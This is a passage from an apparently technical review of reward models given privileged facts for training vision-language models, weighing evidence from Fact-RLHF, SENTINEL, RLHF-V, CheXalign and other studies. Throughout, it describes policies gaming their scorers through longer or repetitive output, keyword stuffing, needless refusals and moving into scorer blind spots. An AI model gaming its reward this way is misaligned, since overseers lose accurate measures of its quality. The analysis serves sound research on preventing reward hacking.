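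If two detectors each wrongly detect 10% of absent objects and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of absent objects, and they will disagree about another 18%. Both would be wrong more often if they tended to make the same errors, as reward models with a common origin do.

Peng and colleagues compared detectors by the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object. They measured this with Object HalBench, which, like CHAIR-s, checks objects in detailed descriptions.

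| Detectors used to build the pairs | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% |
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO World | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO World | 6.6% |

The SENTINEL paper reports that OmDet often found objects that were not there, which fits its weaker result. The main version of SENTINEL, which used both detectors and ignored disputed objects, had a rate of 4.3%. Counting disputed objects as real gave a rate of 10.3%, and counting them as hallucinated gave 8.3%. An F1 reward could likewise remove disputed objects from both the photo's list and the caption's count.

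SENTINEL also gives the policy more precise feedback than a score for the whole caption. Nguyen and colleagues give the F1 score only after the last token, and the KL penalty, which they present as feedback at every token, does not show which object was false. In SENTINEL, both halves of a pair continue the same text, so they differ in only one sentence. When Peng and colleagues trained on the same number of whole-description pairs, the hallucination rate was 10.1%, compared with 4.3% for SENTINEL.

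The main results do not include coverage, so it is less clear whether the descriptions still covered as much of each photo. A judge model rated them slightly more detailed after training, at 8.32 out of 10 compared with 8.21, but its printed instructions are to assess the text and include no object list. SENTINEL also favors sentences that mention at least one object already in the description. Returning to a confirmed object avoids the risk of naming a false one, but it could leave other parts of the photo undescribed.

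### Claims that an object list cannot settle

A reward based on an object list can check only the objects on that list. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR needs a list of categories fixed in advance. COCO's 80 categories include umbrellas and motorcycles but not helmets or trees, so a policy can mention a helmet that isn't in the image without changing its F1 score. Open-vocabulary detectors cover many more names, but Yan and colleagues note that they are unsuited to regions without clear edges, such as grass or sky.

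A list of categories also ignores how many objects of each kind are present. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the starting model describes a skier and invents a snowboarder, a group of spectators, some trees and a chairlift. After training, it describes a skier alone on the slope. COCO has no category for trees or chairlifts. If the synonym list treats snowboarders and spectators as people, as it does players, both match the real skier. The reward for this photo might therefore have penalised none of the four invented items. The policy may have learned from other photos to add fewer background objects in general, a useful side effect that the reward cannot guarantee.

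A reward that matches object words without their context can also penalize true statements. If an image shows a parked motorcycle with no rider, "There is no person on the motorcycle" is true, but a program that only looks up object words will find "person" and count a hallucination. A policy trained on this reward would score higher by not mentioning a rider than by correctly saying there isn't one.

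An object list does not contain the facts needed to check attributes and relationships. Peng and colleagues nevertheless found some improvement in these areas on AMBER, a benchmark that tests several kinds of hallucination separately. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the score for whether objects exist rose by 6.3 points, compared with 4.9 for number, 3.6 for attributes, 2.9 for relationships and 1.0 for actions. SENTINEL's detectors checked only existence, so the other gains must have come from generalisation, perhaps because the model became more cautious overall.

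Nguyen and colleagues suggest extending F1 to pairs such as an object and its colour, or to triples such as "motorcycle, beside, road". The formula would stay the same, but a program would have to extract these claims reliably from both the response and the facts about the photo. COCO's object labels do not record colours or the wording of signs. For the restaurant in the Fact-RLHF illustration, even a complete list of objects would not help the scorer rank "Mexican fast food" above "American fast food".

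## How much reward hacking the added facts prevent

To measure how much reward hacking the facts prevent, developers have to train the same policy with and without them in the reward. Sun and colleagues came close to this with LLaVA-RLHF. They started from one fine-tuned model and compared a seven-billion-parameter policy trained with Fact-RLHF to policies trained with plain RLHF, whose reward model is given only the image, prompt and response.

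| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

LLaVA-Bench mostly measures helpfulness, while MMHal-Bench measures hallucination on a scale from 0 to 6, where higher is better. Plain RLHF with the larger reward model added 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench and nothing on MMHal-Bench. Fact-RLHF kept the gain in helpfulness and added 0.3 on MMHal-Bench. It also avoided most of plain RLHF's loss on MMBench, though it did slightly worse on POPE.

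Replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one, still without facts, raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. The larger model therefore made the answers more appealing but did not improve their hallucination score. Adding the facts changed the LLaVA-Bench score by only 0.7 points, but it was the only change that visibly affected the MMHal-Bench score.

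Sun and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking. They say the policy raised the plain reward by writing longer responses instead of more accurate ones, and that Fact-RLHF made this harder. They do not publish response lengths or the reward over the course of training, so readers cannot check whether the plain reward kept rising while accuracy stalled.

### What an MMHal-Bench score measures

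MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about photos from the OpenImages dataset, covering eight question types and twelve topics. Sun and colleagues wrote the questions and chose ones that made the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate. One asks whether the jam on a slice of toast is strawberry, when the toast has no jam. Others ask for a count, a colour, the position of a boat or a full description.

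A text-only version of GPT-4 grades each response using the question, a human-written answer and the names of some objects in the photo, so the benchmark's judge is also given added facts. It rates responses with a hallucination from 0 to 2 and responses without one from 3 to 6, giving higher ratings within each range to more informative responses.

The average score therefore mixes two things. Let *h* be the share of responses with a hallucination. Let *u* be the average number of points for informativeness, from 0 to 2 for a response with a hallucination and from 0 to 3 for one without. Then

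$$\text{score}=3(1-h)+u$$

Sun and colleagues report the score and *h* for the fine-tuned and final models, which is enough to calculate *u*.

| Model | Score | Hallucination rate (*h*) | Informativeness (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuning only | 1.76 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 7B, Fact-RLHF | 2.05 | 68% | 1.09 |
| 13B, fine-tuning only | 2.43 | 55% | 1.08 |
| 13B, Fact-RLHF | 2.53 | 57% | 1.24 |

The hallucination rate rose slightly at both sizes, by one response out of 96 at 7B and two at 13B, which could easily be chance. The higher scores come entirely from informativeness. This is still a benefit, since a more informative response makes more claims and so has more chances to get one wrong.

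These figures do not show whether the facts prevented hallucination that plain RLHF would have caused, because Sun and colleagues do not report plain RLHF's hallucination rate. If its responses were as informative as Fact-RLHF's, its score of 1.8 implies a rate of about 76%, and the facts prevented a substantial increase. But plain RLHF could also have scored 1.8 with a rate of 68%, the same as Fact-RLHF's, if its responses were less informative. In that case, the facts did not affect the rate.

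The difference between the two methods is also small for a test of this size. Fact-RLHF's unrounded score is 2.05, so it leads plain RLHF by between 0.2 and 0.3 points, a gap that removing the hallucinations from six to ten responses would produce. The noise may be about as large. The original seven-billion-parameter LLaVA scores 1.3 in the ablation and 1.55 in the detailed results, although the two entries appear to be for the same model and agree exactly on the other three benchmarks. That difference of about 0.25 is as large as the effect that Sun and colleagues attribute to Fact-RLHF.

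The results by question type are just as uneven. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the 7B policy improved most on comparing objects, from 1.42 to 2.42, and got worse on questions about things that aren't in the image, from 2.08 to 1.83. At 13B, comparisons got worse, questions about absent things improved from 1.75 to 2.67, and counting fell by a full point. Full descriptions, where captions might be expected to help most, improved at both sizes, but each type has only twelve questions.

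### Captions and rules in one method

As Sun and colleagues define it, Fact-RLHF adds captions to plain RLHF, along with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length. Their ablation has no version with only the captions or only these two scoring rules. The README for the LLaVA-RLHF code also describes captions and known answers as parts of one algorithm.

The known answers are privileged context too, so a gain from captions and answers together would still support giving facts to the scorer. The length penalty, which uses no facts about the image, is a serious rival explanation. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of plain RLHF to longer responses, which a per-token penalty discourages directly. A reward model without captions might have done as well on MMHal-Bench with the same penalty.

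POPE asks yes/no questions about objects, and the correct answer is yes about half the time. The share of yes answers fell from 47.1% for the fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model to 41.8% for LLaVA-RLHF. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 80.7% on the adversarial questions but fell from 86.1% to 84.8% on questions about randomly chosen objects. This looks more like a general shift towards answering no than better perception. The correctness term could have caused the shift as easily as the captions, since it also applies to yes/no questions.

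### What people preferred

Three evaluators compared responses from LLaVA-RLHF and the fine-tuned model without knowing which was which. At 7B, they favoured LLaVA-RLHF in 35 cases and the fine-tuned model in 20, with 41 ties. At 13B, they favoured LLaVA-RLHF in 49 cases and the fine-tuned model in 11, with 36 ties. The 13B preference for LLaVA-RLHF is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This shows that people preferred LLaVA-RLHF's responses, but it gives little evidence about the effect of the added facts. Sun and colleagues present the study as evidence of helpfulness and did not have the evaluators count hallucinations. They also left out plain RLHF, which achieved most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench without any added facts, so the evaluators might have preferred its responses too.

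People can prefer a response because it is more specific, even when the extra detail is a guess. A possible example is LLaVA-RLHF's answer when asked where a photo with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas" was taken. It names an airport that does not appear in the human-written answer.

The same question appears as a worked example in the instructions for MMHal-Bench's judge. The example response says that the photo shows an airport but that the image does not reveal which one, and the instructions count this as free of hallucination. The judge's only facts about the photo are the slogan and a list of object names (clothing, luggage, a building and people), which are not enough to check an answer that names the airport. If the judge counted that answer as free of hallucination anyway, the guess could earn a 5 or 6 for being very informative, and the more cautious answer perhaps a 3 or 4.

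The instructions allow either decision. They warn the judge that the human-written answer may be incomplete, and they encourage detailed analysis. But in another worked example, about a dog under an umbrella on a beach, "near the water" counts as a hallucination because the photo has no water. A judge that cannot see the photo has to infer the absence of water from a human-written answer that never mentions it.

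### Independent tests of LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether responses from two models contained a hallucination. In *RLHF-V*, however, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the facts it was given were incomplete, so they had people label the responses instead.

Their results for LLaVA-RLHF are dated, since all the models are from 2023, but they provide a check by researchers who did not build it. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination. MHumanEval combines the 96 MMHal-Bench questions with 50 requests for detailed descriptions, and human annotators look for every type of error. Object HalBench covers only errors about objects.

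| Model | MMHal-Bench, human labels | MHumanEval | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 70.8 | 80.8 | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6 | 72.6 | 38.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 64.4 | 63.7 | 25.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.1 | 61.0 | 46.3 |
| RLHF-V | 52.1 | 55.5 | 12.2 |

LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated less often than the original LLaVA on all three tests. On MMHal-Bench, the difference was only about five points with human labels. With GPT-4's labels, it was 19 points compared with the smaller LLaVA and 27 points compared with the larger one. The human labels come from a separate evaluation that may have used a stricter standard, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, GPT-4 judged from text alone, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

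On their project page, Sun and colleagues say LLaVA-RLHF is less prone to hallucination than LLaVA or other open models. Yu and colleagues' figures support the comparison with LLaVA but not the broader claim, since InstructBLIP hallucinated less than LLaVA-RLHF on every test in the table. However, InstructBLIP's responses were less informative, scoring 29.5 on MMHal-Bench against 39.9 for LLaVA-RLHF.

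LLaVA-RLHF still hallucinated in long descriptions. If MMHal-Bench and MHumanEval used the same human labels, the percentages imply that about 43 of its 50 detailed descriptions contained a hallucination. When describing a photo of a dog watching television, it added two people, two remote controls, a chair and a bowl. Yu and colleagues use this example to show how confidently LLaVA-RLHF and InstructBLIP describe objects that aren't there.

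Yu and colleagues also tested whether models invent objects that suit a scene, such as a person on a street. These plausible errors should be the hardest for a reward model to detect if it has the same visual weaknesses as the policy. For each of four common scenes, they took the ten most frequent objects and measured how much more often each model hallucinated them in that scene than in general. LLaVA-RLHF still hallucinated them more often in the matching scene, by an average of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.7 for RLHF-V.

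None of these tests includes the fine-tuned model or plain RLHF, so they cannot show what the facts contributed. Another result from Yu and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning may explain much of the improvement over LLaVA. They built RLHF-V from the Muffin model, and fine-tuning Muffin on VQA-v2 questions lowered its MHumanEval rate from 74.7% to 65.1% before any preference training. LLaVA-RLHF's fine-tuning data also included VQA-v2 questions, and its MHumanEval rate is 8.2 points lower than LLaVA's, a smaller difference than the 9.6 points Muffin's rate fell from fine-tuning alone.

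RLHF-V reached its lower rates without giving captions to a scorer. People corrected the false parts of about 1,400 responses, and a version of DPO trained the model to prefer the corrected text, with extra weight on the changed words. The difference from LLaVA-RLHF is partly due to the different starting models. For a closer comparison, Yu and colleagues trained their own model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preference pairs. Training it on 200 of their corrected responses reduced hallucination about as much. Better human labels that show the model which words were wrong may therefore achieve some of what captions are meant to.

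### Reference answers across four model sizes

Yao and colleagues provide newer evidence from their experiments on answering harmless questions and refusing risky ones, which they ran with Qwen3-VL at sizes from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their crudest reward, which they call outcome-only, already has one privileged fact, a label saying whether the prompt is risky. The answer-aware reward adds a reference answer written by a larger Qwen model. If the response contains a share ρ of the reference answer's words, the rule adds

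$$3\sqrt{\rho}$$

A response with a quarter of the words earns 1.5 points, half the maximum. The rule does not use the image or check whether the words form a correct answer.

An evidence-aware reward also uses a list of things visible in the image, which the larger model extracted in advance. The list has 19 entries on average. A response gains points for mentioning items on the list and loses points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classed as reward hacking.

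| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, matched by keyword | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate by between a quarter and a half at every model size. Increasing model size from 2B to 32B with the outcome-only reward lowered the rate by more than adding the reference answer did at 2B.

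Even with the answer-aware reward, the judge rated 26.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses lower than those from before reinforcement learning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share was 41.7%, and the average rating rose by only 0.01 on a ten-point scale. So less hacking than with the outcome-only reward is not proof that training improved the model.

Adding the list of visible things raised the hacking rate again at all four sizes, by 7 to 11 responses on 320 test prompts. Any one of these increases could be chance, but an increase at every size is less likely to be. Yao and colleagues attribute the increases to keyword stuffing. A policy can refuse a harmless question about a kitchen and earn points for mentioning the knives on the counter, even though the mention makes the refusal no more helpful.

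On charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge that could see the image and rated whether it supported the response's claims. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a reliable check matters more than having more information. This is plausible, but the task changed along with the checking method, so they would have to run both checks on the same questions to separate the two effects.

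Qwen3-VL-235B was the judge for charts during training and also measured hacking afterwards. Training may have taught the policy to produce responses this judge scores highly, which would lower the measured rate even if another judge found no improvement. During training, the judge received the image, the question and the response but no reference description, so if it did reduce hacking, that is evidence for a scorer that reads images well, not for one with added facts.

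#### A baseline that favoured refusal

Yao and colleagues designed the outcome-only reward to favour refusal, and they changed its refusal scores when they added the reference answer. The drop from 42.6% to 25.5% at 2B may therefore not be due to the reference answer alone.

| Kind of prompt | Outcome-only: refuse / answer | Answer-aware: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
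| Harmless | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |

The training set had 415 harmless prompts and 234 risky ones, so nearly two thirds were harmless. Even so, under the outcome-only scores, a policy that refused everything would average +0.12 and one that answered everything −0.12. Under the answer-aware scores, refusing everything would average −0.24 and answering everything −0.26, and the rule then halves both averages. The new scores removed almost all of the advantage of refusing everything before the reference answer had any effect, and they may account for part of the reduction in hacking.

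The judge's definition of hacking makes this more likely, because its instructions list generic answers, needless refusals, short refusal templates and excessive caution, but not invented details. The judge is also given a reference response, so the test and a reward for matching reference answers share a standard. The experiment supports the idea that reference answers can stop a policy from refusing too much, but it provides only indirect evidence on whether they stop it from describing objects or colours that aren't in the image.

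A separate chart experiment avoids the problem of refusal. When the reward depended only on the format of the output, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. Accuracy increased by 0.17 per unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that used the known answer. These ratios are a rough guide because a unit of reward means different things under different rules, but they are consistent with the idea that a reward tied to the correct answer is harder to raise without giving correct answers.

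### A comparison that would isolate the facts

Sun and colleagues have not reported an experiment that varies the captions and the rules in Fact-RLHF separately. The table gives the published MMHal-Bench scores for the seven-billion-parameter policy and shows which versions are unreported. It lists their plain RLHF as using none of the rules, which is an assumption.

| | No captions | Captions of the same photo | Captions of another photo |
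|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Length and completeness rules | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| All rules, including known answers | Not reported | 2.1 | Not reported |

Comparing the first two columns within a row would give the effect of the captions, and comparing the last two rows would give the effect of the known answers. The column with captions from another photo would show whether any benefit comes from the facts or only from the extra text.

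Each column needs its own reward model, which should get the same kind of captions in training and in scoring. The preference pairs, prompts, starting policy and KL penalty should be the same in every column. Researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, because two runs with identical settings can give different results. Sun and colleagues have released their preference data and training code, so others could run the missing versions.

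In the evaluation, people who can see the photos should mark each claim as true, false or impossible to tell, without knowing which policy wrote the response. Counting true claims as well as false ones would reveal a policy that lowers its hallucination rate by saying less. Testing on photos from outside COCO would show whether the benefit extends beyond the kind of image that the captions describe. Researchers should also report separate results for claims that the captions mention and claims that they don't.

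To observe reward hacking, researchers would also have to collect these labels at several points during training. If the reward keeps rising after human-rated quality has levelled off or begun to fall, the policy is exploiting the scorer. The added facts prevent reward hacking to the extent that they delay or shrink this gap between reward and quality. Researchers cannot see the gap in final benchmark scores, because a policy may have improved early in training and deteriorated later.

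MMHal-Bench is too small to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points between two policies' hallucination rates. If one policy hallucinates in 68% of its responses and another in 63%, an experiment using separate samples of photos needs about 1,400 responses from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With MMHal-Bench's 96 responses per policy, the difference would have to be close to 20 points. Using the same photos for every policy would reduce the number of responses needed, by an amount that depends on how often the policies fail on the same photos.

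## When the reference facts are missing, incomplete or wrong

Even a large, well-controlled comparison would measure the benefit of added facts only on images that have them, and most images have none. Captions describe only part of a photo, and model-written captions may be false.

### Images that nobody has described

A reward model that relies on captions limits training to annotated images, even though the finished policy doesn't need captions. Holiday photos, screenshots and scanned receipts usually come without them. Sun and colleagues took all their reinforcement-learning prompts from three datasets built on COCO's annotated photos.

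A developer who used the same reward model to train on screenshots would have to leave out the captions that the model has learned to rely on. Sun and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy without captions. Removing the captions from a random share of the preference pairs might prepare a reward model to score with or without them, but it would also leave fewer pairs for learning to use captions.

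It is also unclear whether the policy's caution carries over to other kinds of image. A general habit, such as leaving out low-confidence details, would help with screenshots too, but the policy might instead learn which objects models tend to hallucinate in kitchens and streets, which would not help with screenshots.

MMHal-Bench tests this only in part. The photos and questions were new to the policy, but the twelve topics are COCO's object groups, such as animals, furniture and vehicles. On this test, Fact-RLHF did not lower the hallucination rate compared with fine-tuning alone. Sun and colleagues ran no matching open-ended test on COCO photos, so we can't tell whether the policy learned caution but failed to transfer it, or never learned it.

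Photos from real users can differ from COCO much more than the images in MMHal-Bench do. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) reports that a person in these pictures may appear only as a hand or a torso, or as a printed figure on a magazine or product box. Comparing LLaVA-RLHF with its fine-tuned starting model on such photos would be a harder test of transfer than MMHal-Bench.

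### What captions leave out

*Evaluating authenticity and quality of image captions via sentiment and semantic analyses* (2024) reports that COCO's caption writers were told to describe the important parts of the scene. *nocaps* (2018) found that their captions average about ten words. Fact-RLHF joins five captions of the same photo, but these tend to be very similar, so together they contain much less than five times the information in one.

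Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compared COCO's captions with its object labels for 73 kinds of object. The most frequently omitted kind appeared in the captions about half as often as in the photos. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized.

Captions appear to cover a smaller share of the objects in a photo when the count includes more than COCO's labelled categories. *Are we pretraining it right?* (2020) reports that a detector with 1,600 categories found about 44 objects in each COCO photo. Some of these will be duplicates or false detections, but a few ten-word captions could not name most of the rest. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports that 500 human-labelled Flickr photos contained an average of eight main objects, of which a single caption named 2.7. A scorer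 that had one such caption and treated unmentioned objects as false would penalise about two real objects for each one it rewarded.

Caption writers also leave out properties they consider typical. Misra and colleagues show a yellow scooter that a caption describes as yellow and a bunch of yellow bananas whose colour goes unmentioned. If a policy correctly calls the bananas yellow, the caption does not confirm it.

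An omission can still be evidence. Suppose, as before, that an object is in the photo with probability *q* and that captions mention it in a share *m* of the photos where it appears. If captions never mention absent objects, the chance that an unmentioned object is there is

$$\frac{q(1-m)}{1-qm}$$

Suppose an object has a 50% chance of being in a photo before the captions are considered. If captions mention 95% of dogs, a dog they leave out still has about a 5% chance of being there. If they mention only half of cups, the chance for an omitted cup is 33%. A scorer should therefore treat an omission as much stronger evidence against a dog than against a cup. A trained reward model could learn this difference from its preference pairs, but a rule that treats all omissions alike can't account for it.

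### An illustration with ten claims

In an invented example, the only fact in the captions is that a black motorcycle is parked beside a road. The policy's response contains ten claims, two of them false. The captions provide enough information to check four of the claims, including one of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Captions confirm | There is a motorcycle; it is parked; it is beside a road | – |
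| Captions contradict | – | It is red |
| Captions do not mention | It has a leather seat, two mirrors and a number plate; the road is wet; there is a fence | A helmet hangs from the handlebar |

Suppose that a confirmed claim adds 1 point, a contradicted claim subtracts 1, and one the reference doesn't mention adds nothing. The response scores 2. Changing "red" to "black" raises the score to 4, but removing the mention of the helmet doesn't change the score, so training doesn't remove it.

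If claims missing from the reference also lose a point each, the response scores −4. Removing the helmet gains the policy a point, but so does removing the leather seat or the fence. Its highest-scoring response says only that a black motorcycle is parked beside a road. That response contains no hallucinations but omits five true details.

In the example so far, training only removes inventions that can be detected from the captions. It can also add new ones if the scorer rewards detail. Suppose the first rule applies, but each unmentioned claim earns 0.2 points because annotators tended to prefer fuller answers. The original response now scores 3.2. The policy corrects the colour and adds twelve more unmentioned details, of which ten are true and two false, the same accuracy as before. Its score rises to 7.6, but the number of false claims rises from two to three, and all three are about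 things the captions don't mention.

The real outcome could be worse, because a policy will probably state the details it is surest of first, so the ones it adds later will be less accurate. The policy could also avoid a subject that captions usually cover, such as the colour of the main object, and write about the background instead. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that training generally moves a policy into a scorer's blind spots because high rewards are easier to get there. Fact-RLHF's length penalty would discourage the added details, whether true or false.

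Results in *CCCaption* (2026) fit this account. The three-billion-parameter model from CapRL, which rewards captions for helping a text-only model answer questions, scored 0.86 points worse on hallucination than the Qwen2.5-VL model it started from. CCCaption also rewards correctness, by splitting each caption into short claims and having a judge score each one. Its two-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 points better on hallucination than the model it started from. Both changes are small, and the two methods started from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correctness reward.

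### Captions written by a model

A developer can use a vision-language model to write captions much longer than ten words for any image, including a screenshot. The scorer then treats any mistakes in those captions as facts.

In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are by checking 1,000 samples from each of three large datasets, one of which is their own.

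| Dataset | Details per caption | Hallucinated details | Captions with no hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 6.95 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Capfusion-120M | 2.58 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

A caption from the first dataset contains about 1.7 false details on average, and one from the third about 0.3. Reaching the lower figure took human work, with people correcting the captions that GPT-4o first wrote for the new dataset. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the corrected captions, then used repeated rounds of DPO to train it to prefer captions without hallucinations. The DPO training raised the share of such captions on a held-out test from 48.3% to 77.9%. The remaining rate of false details, 4.2%, is close to the error rate in Perception-R1's lists of visual facts.

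These error rates are for captions intended for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues did not use the captions in a reward, so the rates do not show how much a policy trained with such a reward would hallucinate. That depends on how the false details in the captions interact with the policy's responses.

Suppose a generated caption for a photo of a motorcycle mentions a helmet that isn't there, and the reward counts how many of the caption's details a response includes. If none of the policy's responses mentions a helmet, they all miss the same amount of reward, and the difference cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The false detail affects training only when some responses mention a helmet and others don't, and then it makes the policy more likely to mention one. False details therefore do the most damage when the policy already tends to invent the same ones.

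When a reward penalises contradictions with the caption, an error in the caption can train the policy to leave out details it sees correctly. If the caption calls a black motorcycle red, responses that say "black" score below responses that don't mention the colour.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to filter out. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) finds that most of a generated caption is usually correct and that the errors concern colour, spatial relations, quantity and specific features. In one example, a caption describes some envelopes as likely for mailing, apparently because "envelopes" and "mailing" often occur together in text. An object detector would confirm that the envelopes are present but could not check their purpose. A policy built on a similar language model might well make the same claim, and the caption would then support it.

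### Radiologists' reports as the reference

Some specialist images come with descriptions that experts wrote as part of their work. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used radiologists' existing reports to train models that describe chest X-rays, so nobody had to write descriptions for training.

For each scan, the fine-tuned model generated four reports. A text-only judge scored each against the radiologist's report, and the highest- and lowest-scoring reports became a preference pair for DPO or one of four related algorithms. Hein and colleagues tried two judges: GREEN, a language-model metric designed for radiology, and BERTScore, the general measure of textual similarity that MOCHa also uses.

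GREEN introduced a new error, repetition. Before DPO training, reports from the model CheXagent averaged 55.8 words, close to the radiologists' 58.4. Reports from the DPO version with the highest GREEN score averaged 140.2 words, and most of the extra text repeated findings, either verbatim or paraphrased. The preferred and rejected reports had differed in length by only 6.9% on average, so training greatly amplified a small difference.

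Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled score:

$$\text{LC-GREEN}=\frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max\left(\dfrac{\text{words in the model's report}}{\text{words in the radiologist's report}},\,1\right)}$$

The score is halved for a report twice as long as the reference, with no penalty for reports shorter than the reference. This score was used to choose among trained versions, but the preference pairs were not rebuilt. The DPO version that scored highest averaged 68.7 words per report.

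To check for real improvement, Hein and colleagues used CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture, from the generated report and the radiologist's and compares them. With the best algorithm for each judge, CheXagent's average score rose from 47.9 to 51.7 with GREEN and to 54.6 with BERTScore. They were surprised that BERTScore, the cruder measure, did better, and suggest that training exploited GREEN more. With a stronger model, CheXagent-2, the order reversed: GREEN raised the score from 55.1 to 56.4 and BERTScore left it at 55.0. The CheXbert score also relies on the radiologist's report, so anything missing from that report affects both the judge and the check.

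The study's training scans came from an emergency department, and one of its test sets came from inpatient and outpatient centres. With GREEN as judge, CheXagent's best length-controlled score improved by 34% on test scans from the training source and 32% on those from the new one. For CheXagent-2, the improvements were 14% and 5%. The policy's gains can therefore carry over to images from outside the training source, though both sets are chest X-rays and the same kind of judge supplied the scores.

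A radiologist also marked up reports for three scans. For one scan, CheXagent-2 had missed small collections of fluid around both lungs and wrongly described most of the lungs as clear. After training, it corrected both errors, which could be found by checking against the reference report. But its new report also called the heart and the centre of the chest "stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier scan, and the reference report contains no such comparison. The model had made a similar remark before training.

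Expert references can also contain information that the image doesn't show. Radiologists often have a patient's earlier scan, and their reports may say that something has not changed. A policy that receives only the new scan can reproduce such a statement only by guessing, and a text-only judge will reward it when the guess matches the report.

### Answering from the policy's own description

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-rewarding method as a way to avoid human descriptions and labels from larger models. A policy describes an image and answers a question about it, then tries to answer again from the description alone. This second attempt replaces the reference description, so the method can train on images without captions. It still needs a known answer to check the attempt, and Li and colleagues took about 47,000 questions with answers from 24 existing datasets.

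The reward for a description also depends on the policy's reasoning, so an accurate description earns nothing if the policy then makes an arithmetic mistake. A useless description can still earn the reward if the policy guesses correctly, which happens a quarter of the time with random guessing on a four-option question, and more often if the question's wording gives the answer away.

Li and colleagues trained three models on the same data, once with this reward and once with the answer reward alone. The table shows the average score over seven benchmarks and the score on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions designed to expose hallucination.

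| Starting model | Average: answer only | Average: Vision-SR1 | HallusionBench: answer only | HallusionBench: Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1 | 48.8 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

All three models improved modestly on both measures. At one point the paper compares Vision-SR1 with an older model trained only on mathematics, which gives Vision-SR1 a lead of 9.4 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions. Its lead over the baseline trained on the same data is 0.4 points.

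Li and colleagues also measured the "language shortcut rate", which is how often a model answers correctly after writing a description from which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cannot recover the answer. They report that the rate fell from 10.1% to 9.8% with the new reward for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the simple mean of the seven published benchmark rates is 8.7% with or without the reward. The rate fell on three benchmarks, rose on three and stayed the same on one. For the smaller model, the simple mean fell from 9.1% to 8.4%.

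Even a clear fall in the shortcut rate would not show that descriptions contain fewer invented details. The rate counts a truthful description as a failure if it leaves out something the question requires, and neither the rate nor the reward accounts for false details that do not affect the answer.

### A scorer that marks unsupported words

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERCEVAL, a trained scorer that works without captions. It receives the image, the question and the response, checks the response's claims against the image one at a time, and lists the exact words that are wrong. PERCEVAL is given no outside facts when it scores, but it learned to recognise errors from labels supplied during training.

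To make those labels, Min and colleagues mainly used visual search questions, which require finding a particular object in a large image. An open vision-language model answered each question three times, and a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the answers step by step and marked the hallucinated words. PERCEVAL then learned to reproduce these checks through supervised fine-tuning. If the stronger model misreads an image, PERCEVAL learns to flag true words or accept false ones.

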